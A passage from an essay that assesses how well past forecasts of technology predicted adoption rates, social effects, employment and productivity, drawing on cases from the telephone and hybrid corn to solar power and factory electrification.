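Stoll later called the article a howler. It was wrong about what would eventually happen, but it would have looked right for some time. By the Census Bureau's count, online sales made up less than 1 per cent of American retail sales in 2000, between 4 and 5 per cent in 2010 and about 16 per cent in 2024.

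Online shopping spread much faster than a sceptic had predicted in 1995 but much more slowly than enthusiasts predicted four years later, so it is a weaker example than mobile phones or solar power. In 1999 the market research firm Forrester expected Americans to spend $184 billion online in 2004. The Census Bureau counted about $70 billion, although its figure leaves out travel. Quartz's claim that the disruption went beyond what even the optimists had projected doesn't fit the forecasts of the dot-com boom.

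### Whether forecasters could have picked them out

Solar power had a long enough cost record to forecast from. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) collected historical costs for 66 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They modelled each cost as falling by a steady percentage each year, with random shocks. To test the model, they made forecasts for past years using only the data available beforehand, then compared them with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the model implied, so a forecaster can use it to give a realistic range of error. Solar panel costs fell by about 10 per cent a year.

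Specialists' models did worse than that simple trend. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and every projection was below 6 per cent, but the actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 per cent a year leaves the cost at 77 per cent of its starting level, while a fall of 15 per cent a year leaves it at 20 per cent. Models that overestimated the cost by this much were bound to expect too little solar power.

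In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared old expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts they produced from cost trends, using data from the same period. The trend forecasts were generally closer to the actual costs in 2019, and those costs fell within the trend forecasts' stated ranges more often. Both kinds of forecast still underestimated progress for almost every technology. The sample is small and comes from a single industry that governments were strongly promoting, so trends may not beat experts by as much elsewhere.

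Falling costs can also mislead forecasters. A forecaster in 1970 who looked for technologies on a steep learning curve could easily have chosen nuclear power, whose early fall in cost did not last. The large size of each reactor would have been a useful warning. Factories make nearly identical solar panels by the hundred million, so manufacturers can test improvements within months. A reactor takes years to build, so improvements come far more slowly. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues found in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020) that energy technologies with smaller units tended to spread faster and have higher learning rates. But technologies with small units can still fail, as the desktop Picturephone did.

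Forecasts that extend past growth can also be wrong, as the old forecasts of American electricity demand were. Extending the trend was safer for solar power in 2018, when panels supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's electricity and had plenty of room to grow. It becomes riskier as that share rises, and growth in yearly installations had already slowed by 2025.

Even a perfect cost forecast can't predict when people will adopt a technology unless the forecaster knows the price at which they will buy it. For solar power this price was fairly easy to work out, because panels produce electricity, which people already bought in huge quantities at public prices. Someone in 2010 could have estimated when solar electricity would undercut coal and gas in sunny countries, though not how soon grids would cope with power that stops at night. Mobile phones had no such benchmark. In 1981 an analyst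 might have guessed from the falling price of computer chips that handsets would become cheap, and Albright's finding that forecasts in computing and communication did best suggests that this reasoning was sound. But the analyst could not have predicted from price trends that teenagers would each want a phone.

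## Case histories: social effects that forecasters missed or invented

A forecaster who correctly predicts that most homes will have a telephone must still predict how people will use it and how others will react. Forecasts of these social effects have a bad reputation. In 1968 a group of experts published a book of predictions about 2018. The historian Jill Lepore later concluded that most of the machines they expected now exist, but that most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968", according to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018). Wise found a similar gap in older American forecasts. Caslon Analytics' *Forecasting* calls predictions of specific technologies poor and predictions of their implications even worse.

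Some of Lepore's examples don't fit her summary. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would use networks to send pictures and text and to operate distant computers, on nearly the scale of the telephone. He said he could not guess the consequences. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool predicted that a researcher in 2018 would be able to combine people's school, shopping and social security records without leaving the desk. He saw the threat to privacy but left open what the law would allow.

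Pierce and Pool both limited themselves to direct effects, which come from using a technology for its purpose. Other effects depend on how people and institutions respond. A telephone lets a manager talk to a distant factory, for example, but whether the firm then moves its head office depends on rents, taxes and what its rivals do.

### The telephone

Pool's later book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) collects predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War about how the telephone would affect business, cities, farms, crime and much else, and compares them with the outcomes.

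Alexander Graham Bell made one of the earliest and best forecasts. In March 1878, two years after his patent, he described to investors a network of wires that would join homes, shops and factories through a central office, with further wires joining the offices of different cities. At the time, most customers rented telephones in pairs to link two fixed points.

William Preece of the British Post Office told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that the British needed telephones less than Americans did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Britain did adopt the telephone much more slowly. But the Post Office also ran the telegraph and restricted the private telephone companies that competed with it, so Preece's employer helped make his prediction come true. Bell could also help bring about what he predicted. Pool noticed that the most successful forecasters understood both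 the engineering and the market, and were often in a position to build what they predicted.

People expected the telephone to help them summon doctors faster and to make farm life less lonely, and it did. Two opposite forecasts about cities also came true. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued in 1908 that skyscrapers depended on the telephone, since a tall building without it would need so many lifts for messengers that little room would remain for offices. H. G. Wells had predicted in 1901 that telephones and fast transport would let cities spread across the countryside. Firms in the same trade had needed to stay within walking distance of one another, but the telephone let many move to high floors and many others to distant suburbs. It was easy to foresee that communication over a distance would get cheaper, but the shape of cities also depended on land prices, zoning laws and the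 car.

Carty also believed that a worldwide telephone system would make a common language necessary and unite humanity in brotherhood. Commercial calls across the Atlantic began in 1927, but neither effect followed, and the Second World War began twelve years later.

Many early enthusiasts expected people to listen to concerts by telephone. A company in Budapest sent news and music to several thousand subscribers from 1893, but radio later did the same job more cheaply. The enthusiasts had foreseen the demand for entertainment at home but not the device that would meet it. American telephone companies, meanwhile, missed the demand for social calls, even though their customers were already making them. The companies advertised the telephone for business and errands, and until the 1920s many of their managers treated friendly chat as a misuse of the line.

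### Ogburn on aviation

William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, tried to forecast social effects systematically. He thought an invention directly changes what people do, and that their new habits then cause further changes, each usually weaker than the last. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, he enjoyed speculating about a link between the tin can and the falling birth rate. In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), he and two colleagues listed the uses of aircraft and traced their possible effects on areas including family life, cities and international relations.

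Many people were wildly optimistic about flying at the time. Turchin quotes, as a failure, a 1951 forecast of a personal two-seat helicopter small enough to land on a lawn. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, Ogburn was more sober because he looked at what ordinary people thought and felt and gave less weight to the hopes of the industry's promoters.

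Even so, he predicted that population growth would slow because families would rather own and fly an aircraft than have more children. Both parts of this forecast were wrong. American manufacturers sold about 33,000 light aircraft in 1946 but fewer than 4,000 in 1949, and the birth rate rose after the war and stayed high until about 1960.

A forecast like this is right only if families want aircraft and can afford them, the cost competes with the cost of children, and couples respond by having fewer children. Four such steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, would together have a 41 per cent chance. Ogburn's forecast failed at the first step, the adoption of aircraft, so we can't tell from the record whether he was right about how owners would behave.

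He knew that this could happen. In a 1947 article, excerpted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he warned that much can go wrong between an invention's patent and its use. His example was newspapers sent by radio to a printer in the home, which had to compete with cheap newspapers delivered by post or messenger. Several American stations tried the idea in the 1930s and 1940s, and it failed.

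### Why uses are hard to foresee

Ogburn knew what an aeroplane was for, but the uses of many inventions are unclear at first. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg tried to explain why in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*.

New technologies usually start out primitive. In the late 1940s Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, saw no large market for computers. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been about right for the computers of the time. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes all working at once. Watson failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable later machines would become.

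An invention's value can also depend on another invention that isn't ready. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser, because light had never mattered to telephone companies. In the early 1960s, lasers were of little use for telephone calls because glass fibres weren't yet clear enough to carry their light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000.

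Finally, people tend to think of a new technology as an addition to an old one. Americans in the 1830s thought of railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was too rough to dig. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between points that wires could not reach, such as ships. Carty, who had been so perceptive about skyscrapers, said in 1915 that the wireless telephone would mainly extend the wired system to inaccessible places. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, saw that radio could bring news and music into every home, and later built a business on the idea at RCA.

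This last reason doesn't explain the lawyers' mistake. The laser was a newly discovered phenomenon, and Rosenberg himself says it had no clear predecessor, so its inventors had no old product to compare it with.

Medicines show how long it can take to discover a technology's uses. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than twenty conditions, including some that don't involve the heart. Aspirin had been on sale for nearly a century before researchers established that it helps prevent heart attacks.

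Rosenberg presents all this as evidence that an invention's effects stay uncertain long after engineers have shown that it works, but several of his examples are partly failures to predict capability. Watson was wrong about what later computers would be able to do, and the lawyers were wrong about what lasers could do once someone had made better fibres. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences was wrong only about capability in 1940, when it judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Radio broadcasting is the clearest case of a use that most experts overlooked, but it also needed better transmitters than Marconi's first ones.

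Forecasters also did better on first uses than on later ones. Ships were an important early market for radio, as forecasters expected. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, the New York Times suggested it might improve hearing aids, which were among the first products to use transistors.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal and says he deliberately chose some of the century's most important innovations. That selection makes surprises look more common than they are, because an invention that served only its intended purpose is less likely to become one of the most important. This problem affects the evidence from medicines less, since doctors commonly find new uses for ordinary drugs too.

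### Automation and the fear of mass unemployment

Everyone could see that automation was meant to produce more with less labour. The dispute was about how the rest of the economy would respond. Ogburn, too, had worried that machines would take jobs. In *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'*, Kim and Solovey (2022) connect his views with his theory of cultural lag, the idea that institutions and habits adapt to a new technology only after a delay.

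Around 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to slaves and warned that people who competed with them would have to accept the economic conditions of slaves. He wrote that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (quoted in The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis*, 2020). Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, recalled that Wiener had predicted a decade or more of ruin and despair. American unemployment averaged about 4.5 per cent in the 1950s, compared with around 25 per cent at the worst point of the depression.

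The warnings grew louder in the early 1960s, when unemployment stayed above 5 per cent. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 26 writers, academics and activists including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent a memorandum to President Johnson. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines were creating "almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. They expected productivity to rise faster than the 3.5 per cent a year of 1961 to 1963. They also thought that black unemployment was unlikely to fall much, and that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if automation spread through services as many experts expected.

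As evidence, they estimated that the economy had gained 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but that private industry had created only about 200,000 of them through its own efforts. They also pointed out that the official unemployment rate left out people who had given up looking for work.

The forecasts failed quickly. Unemployment fell to about 4 per cent by early 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. The rate for non-white workers fell from nearly 10 per cent in 1964 to 6.4 per cent in 1969, and private employers added more than nine million jobs over the same five years. The Vietnam War helped, but the fall had begun earlier, after a large tax cut in 1964. The Committee had also argued that only military and space spending, about a tenth of national output, kept unemployment down. But in 2000 unemployment was 4 per cent, with military spending at only about 3 per cent of output.

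The sociologist Daniel Bell thought such forecasters had confused changes in particular industries with changes in the whole economy. In The New York Review of Books in 1965, he cited a survey of ten federal agencies where data-processing machines had affected 1.3 million employees. Over three years the machines displaced 1,600 people, of whom 2 per cent, or about 32, lost their jobs. The survey measured only direct effects on existing staff, so it would have missed anyone the agencies would otherwise have hired.

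### What the automation commission predicted

Congress had asked for a more thorough answer. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea of a sharp break in technical progress, either recently or in the next ten years. Its members included Bell, the economist Robert Solow, and union and business leaders.

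The Commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but that total unemployment depended mainly on demand. Unemployment falls only when output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for any cut in working hours. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, and unemployment rose. Over the next five years output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent, although technology was still advancing.

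The Commission also published projections for 1975 by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table compares them with the Bureau's later figures.

| Share of American workers | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Blue-collar | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |
| Service | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Farm | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

These were good forecasts. A forecaster who assumed no change would have put the white-collar share 5.6 points too low, compared with 1.5 for the Bureau. Clerical workers, whom office computers might have been expected to replace, numbered 15.1 million in 1975, half a million more than projected. Total employment was about 3 per cent below the projection. The Bureau had assumed that the government would keep unemployment at 3 per cent, but the rate reached 8.5 per cent in the recession of 1975. The forecasters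 were right about the mix of jobs, which followed steady trends, but wrong about economic policy and the business cycle.

### Herbert Simon on machines and jobs

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, said in a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future" (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). The two also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

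Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work a man can do". The American Interest dates it to 1956, but AGIRecord's *simon-1965* traces it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. In a 1960 essay he had predicted that machines would be able to perform every human function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years", so both forecasts should have come true by 1985. In that year computers could not hold an ordinary conversation or do all the work of an office or a building site.

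However, he disagreed with the alarmists about jobs. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he wrote that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He called automation a bogeyman that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

Simon's argument relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. Suppose a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. A firm with limited computer time will use it for the accounts, where each hour saves more human work, and keep its stenographers, although the computer is better at both jobs. Simon therefore expected the share of stenographers among employees to rise under these conditions. Instead, dictation machines and word processors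 replaced most stenographers. His speeds were only an illustration, but they show that forecasters can't use the principle to predict which jobs will survive without good estimates of what machines will be able to do.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay "hold up remarkably well". Simon expected people to move out of routine production and into maintenance, design, management and personal services, and many did. He also thought machines would replace problem-solving more easily than eyes, hands and legs, and progress in AI has largely followed that order. Langlois himself predicted that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that do a narrow set of things well, but general-purpose AI models have since cast doubt on that forecast.

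Judged by outcomes, Simon reversed the usual pattern, since he was badly wrong about capability but much closer to the truth about employment. The number of people in work in the United States rose from about 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985. Unemployment was higher in 1985, at 7.2 per cent, but mainly because of a deep recession a few years earlier.

He was less accurate about family income. In the 1966 letter he forecast average family incomes of $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006, in 1966 dollars. Adjusted for consumer prices, those figures come to about $47,000 in 1986 dollars and $174,000 in 2006 dollars. The actual averages were about $35,000 and less than $80,000. The economist Robert Heilbroner had objected that such incomes would eventually exceed what people could want to spend, according to *Automation Anxiety* (2013), but incomes never rose enough to test this.

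Simon's forecast required incomes to double every twenty years, or grow by about 3.5 per cent a year. Incomes grew more slowly than that in the decades that followed, but the forecast was very modest for someone who expected machines to be capable of all human work by 1985. In 2021, Davidson took seriously the possibility that advanced AI could lead to growth about ten times as fast as Simon had forecast.

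Simon's correct forecast about jobs is also weaker evidence for his economics than it looks. He claimed that people would stay employed even if machines could do everything, but machines still could not do everything by 1985, so his claim had not been tested. Someone who thought his forecast of machine ability was absurd would also have predicted that most people would still have jobs.

Comparative advantage also doesn't fully answer Wiener's argument about slave labour. It implies that people will always be relatively best at something, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Horses may still have been relatively good at some farm tasks after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

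## Measured rates of diffusion

Economists have also measured how fast technologies spread, beyond the famous cases. Their results show how long people have usually taken to adopt something that works, but not whether forecasters were right.

### Hybrid corn and profit

The classic study is about hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines of maize and which yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each American state and in smaller districts. He used the logistic curve,

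Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where Y is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which it levels off, b is the speed and a fixes the position on the calendar. Growth is fastest when the share reaches half of K. These numbers summarised each area's history, and Griliches looked for reasons why they differed.

Starting dates for hybrid corn varied by more than a decade. Farmers in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois planted hybrids on 10 per cent of their corn land in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay. A hybrid suits only a certain length of growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies began where farmers grew the most corn,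 because they expected the largest profits there.

The method for breeding hybrid corn dated from about 1918. Iowa reached 10 per cent adoption 18 years later, while Alabama took more than 30 years. Farmers in Alabama spent much of that time waiting for seed that worked there, so a capability forecast that was right for Iowa would have been wrong for Alabama.

Griliches treated the year when hybrid use reached 10 per cent as the year when good seed became available, but a late date could also mean that farmers were slow to adopt seed they could already get. He therefore checked it against the year when hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in local yield trials. The two measures put the districts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

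Once seed was available, hybrid corn went from 12 to 88 per cent of corn land in about four years in Iowa and about eight in Alabama. The percentage gain in yield was similar everywhere, so farmers with high yields gained more bushels per acre, and those with more acres of corn gained more per farm. Differences in yield and acreage explained much of the variation in how fast hybrids spread, and helped to explain why their final share of corn land varied. By 1959 nearly all corn land in most of the Corn Belt was planted with hybrids, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent because the seed wasn't profitable on poorer land.

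Sociologists had attributed adoption to farmers' personality, education and social position. Griliches tried some such measures and found that they didn't explain the differences between states, though he accepted that they might determine which farmers in a district adopted first. He admitted that poor people and poor corn usually went together, which made the effects of the two hard to separate. The western plains were an exception. Farmers there were slow to adopt because the land was bad for corn, not because they were poor.

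A forecaster in 1935 could have used corn yields and farm sizes to predict fairly well which regions would switch to hybrid corn fastest. But Griliches compared regions adopting the same technology, so his results can't be used to predict when a different one will be adopted.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass, then at Purdue University, proposed the standard model for forecasting sales of new products. Bass (1969) assumed that the chance of a person buying a product for the first time depends on how many others have already bought it:

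dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and dF/dt is the rate at which that fraction grows. The fraction who haven't bought yet is (1 − F), and (p + qF) is the chance per year that one of them buys. The "coefficient of innovation", p, is the chance that someone buys without any influence from earlier buyers, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The term qF, where q is the "coefficient of imitation", grows as more people own the product, since others copy them or hear about it from them. If p is zero, the equation gives Griliches's logistic curve, which stays at zero unless someone has already bought. If q is zero, sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on.

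*The Bass Model*, a teaching text, defines the market as a group of customers "all of whom will eventually adopt the product". The model therefore describes how a successful product spreads and does not account for the possibility that a product fails.

Sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) reports that p averaged 0.03 and q averaged 0.38 across 213 earlier applications of the model. With these values, sales peak after ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6 years. If p is 0.003 and q is unchanged, they peak after ln(126.7)/0.383, or about 13 years.

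Cutting p to a tenth also cuts first-year sales to about a tenth of their former share of the market. A forecaster who knew the size of the market would notice this at once, but usually nobody knows it. Suppose product A has p = 0.03 and a market of one million people, while product B has p = 0.003 and a market of ten million. With q = 0.38 for both, the model gives these sales:

| Year | Sales of A (thousands) | Sales of B (thousands) |
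|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 49 | 53 |
| 3 | 65 | 77 |
| 4 | 83 | 110 |
| 5 | 98 | 157 |

After two years, products A and B have almost the same sales, but A will peak at about 110,000 sales a year and B will peak more than six years later, at about 965,000. The curves separate clearly by the fourth or fifth year only if no recession, price cut or new competitor disturbs them. The first mobile phone companies had the same problem, because a few thousand customers could have meant either a small market or an enormous one.

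Bass fitted the model to historical sales of eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. Kohli and colleagues call the model excellent at "backcasting" but unreliable early in a product's life. They used the first four, six or eight years of sales of 32 American household products, from the dishwasher to the video game, to predict the total number of buyers one to three years later. The predictions were off by 34 per cent on average.

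Kohli and colleagues also made forecasts without a product's own sales, using only the pattern for similar products, the launch year and the time between invention and launch. The average error of these forecasts was slightly smaller, at 32 per cent. Adding early sales reduced it to 26 per cent. The researchers seem to have derived the patterns from the same 32 products they then forecast, which would make the method look more accurate than it is, and all 32 were successes.

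Choosing which curve to use is also hard. *Technological Forecasting*, a 1998 paper by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, lists 29 candidate models and sorts them into three classes by when growth is fastest. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, so they combined forecasts from several models. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) describes later extensions of the Bass model that include prices, successive generations of a product and random shocks. But more flexible models still need data. According to the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, the classic model gives stable estimates only once sales have peaked, when it is no longer needed.

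### Average lags across countries

Before a product is on sale, a forecaster can only look at how long other technologies took to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention.

"Adopted" here means roughly that people in the country had begun to use the technology. Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later growth. Use normally grows steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still growing steeply probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The data cover only each country's own merchant fleet, so they exclude the foreign steamers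 that had been calling at Nigerian ports for about a century by 1959.

Comin and Hobijn's method often fails. In the 2008 version of their paper, they discarded nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates because these dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention. Among the estimates they kept, the lag between invention and adoption averaged 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for more than half of the variation, and differences between countries for much less.

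Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average adoption lag of 42 years for 25 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the list to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. All three studies use similar methods and much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies. The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' averages.

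| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

### Arrival and depth of use

A country with a few hundred telephones in its capital has adopted the telephone in this sense. Comin and Mestieri therefore estimated separately how intensively each country used a technology once it had arrived, measured by quantities such as the number of telephones or tons of steel, after allowing for income. Average intensity outside a group of 17 rich, mostly Western countries was 47 per cent of the level in that group.

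Over two centuries, the delay between a new technology's arrival in rich countries and its arrival in poor ones shrank, but the gap in how much people used it widened. A forecast for a poor country could therefore correctly predict when a technology would arrive but greatly overestimate how much people would use it.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that technologies don't follow a logistic S-curve once the measure of diffusion includes how much each adopter uses them. For example, the share of homes with electricity stops rising when every home is connected, but each household can keep using more electricity.

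Fink and colleagues found that the gap had closed for the newest technologies, and estimated that developing countries used 4G at 135 per cent of the rich countries' level. However, their figures for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone living within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone, so these figures show how quickly companies put up masts. For mobile phones and the internet, they estimated average use at less than half of the rich countries' level.

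### Whether lags are getting shorter

Comin and Hobijn estimated that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, and that this speed-up was almost the same before and after 1950. In Comin and Mestieri's data, a technology invented a century later took about a third as long to reach countries overall, and about half as long to reach Western ones.

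Some of this trend comes from how researchers choose their data. These studies date the internet from 1983, and Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so the longest lag they could have observed for it was 20 years. Countries that had not adopted it by then are left out of the average. The early samples also included only technologies that had already spread widely, which left out recent inventions that were still spreading slowly. When Fink and colleagues added solar power, electric cars and wind power, they found lags of 56, 37 and 23 years, all longer than the 14 years for mobile phones.

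The absence of late adopters from the data can't explain the whole trend toward shorter lags, though. These studies date mobile phones from 1973, so the data could have shown lags of nearly 30 years, but nine out of ten of Comin and Mestieri's estimates for mobile phones were 19 years or less. Most of the estimates for ships, railways and telephones were far longer.

The starting date matters just as much. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but Americans could buy electric cars in the 1890s. The lag is more than a century if counted from then, and almost zero if counted from the first mass-produced models with lithium batteries, around 2010. Nearly all of the estimated adoption dates also fall within a year or so of 2010, the first year in the data, so the average lag of 37 years may partly reflect when the records begin.

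Kohli and colleagues divided the lag into two parts for their household products. The time from the last important patent to substantial sales averaged 8.3 years and had not shortened. The time from then to peak sales averaged 19.6 years and was shorter for more recent products. But four of the five most recently launched products, including the video recorder and the personal computer, had not peaked when the data ended in 1992, so the second average excludes them. Those two had been on sale for 17 years by then, so including them would have weakened the trend.

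Countries, especially poor ones, have almost certainly become quicker to start using new technologies. There is much weaker evidence that people in a leading economy now move faster from a working version of a technology to its widespread use.

### What counts as use

How long diffusion appears to take depends on the choice of end date as well as start date. Mobile phones reached 5 per cent of Americans 20 years after Motorola's demonstration and nearly 40 per cent after 27 years.

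People can also use a technology without relying on it. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Most tested it on a small part of the farm, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids rose well before the share of land planted with them. A forecast that half of farmers would "use" hybrid corn by some year could therefore be right if use is measured by farmers who had tried it, but several years early if it is measured by land planted.

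The Bass model counts first purchases, so it treats a blender left in the cupboard the same as one used every day. Visitor counts, such as Fink and colleagues' figure of 500 million monthly ChatGPT users by mid-2023, have a similar weakness. The share of land planted with hybrid crops or the amount of electricity generated is a better guide to regular use.

None of these studies measured dependence, meaning what people would lose if they had to give the technology up. A cotton planter who used a mechanical picker would appear in the statistics as an adopter whether or not he had kept the mules and tenants he would need to stop using it after one bad season.

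### Using an average lag in a forecast

A forecaster who knows only the date by which a technology will work could not predict its adoption well by adding 41 or 45 years to that date, because the lags vary so much. In Comin and Mestieri's data, a tenth of the lags were 8 years or less and a tenth were 82 years or more.

Knowing when a technology was invented helps a little in predicting how long it will take to come into use. If the trends in data from Comin and Mestieri and from Fink and colleagues continued, a technology invented in 2020 would take eight to ten years to come into use in a typical rich country. But invention dates explained only about a quarter of the variation among rich countries in the first study and a fifth in the second. The trends also cover many countries that imported the technology, so adoption might well be faster in the country where it was invented.

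Widespread use takes longer. In the Bass model, sales peak when slightly under half of the eventual buyers have bought, and sales of the American household products peaked about 20 years after launch. The eight to ten years that the Japanese experts allowed between "technical realisation" and "social realisation" was therefore reasonable for first use, but probably too short for most people to have the technology.

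These averages also leave out technologies that never spread. None of these studies gives an adoption lag for supersonic airliners or flying platforms. An average lag applies only if the technology spreads, so the forecaster needs a separate estimate of whether it will. If a working technology has a 60 per cent chance of ever becoming common, and half of the technologies that become common do so in less than 20 years, it has a 30 per cent chance of being common within 20 years.

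Adoption lags differ more between technologies than between countries, so the most useful extra information is about the technology. For hybrid corn, the useful facts were how much each user stood to gain and whether breeders had to redesign the seed for each region. A forecaster can often learn such facts before the first sale.

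## From widespread use to economic growth

Even a technology that many firms already use can take years to raise output. In the decade to 1919, while electric motors were replacing steam engines, output per hour of work in American factories grew by only about 1 per cent a year, before growing by more than 5 per cent a year over the next decade.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. David pointed out that 1900 was about as long after Edison's lamp and first power stations as 1990 was after the first memory chips and microprocessors. In 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light.

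### How motors changed the factory

For most of the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

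The first electric motors in factories replaced only the engine. In one Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. Large factories had little to gain from switching, because a big steam engine was usually cheaper to run than a motor.

Some manufacturers then adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, so that an idle department could be switched off. A typical factory cut its use of coal by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of its products, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

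The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, so it usually cost more to install. But once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed through them and carry heavy parts by overhead crane. They could also put up lighter buildings, often single-storey. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify, so their results were probably better than an average factory could expect.

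Engineers therefore knew about the main benefit two decades before it appeared in national statistics. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and one engineer was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. Unit drive did win, but later than they expected, and group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

### Why the gains arrived in the 1920s

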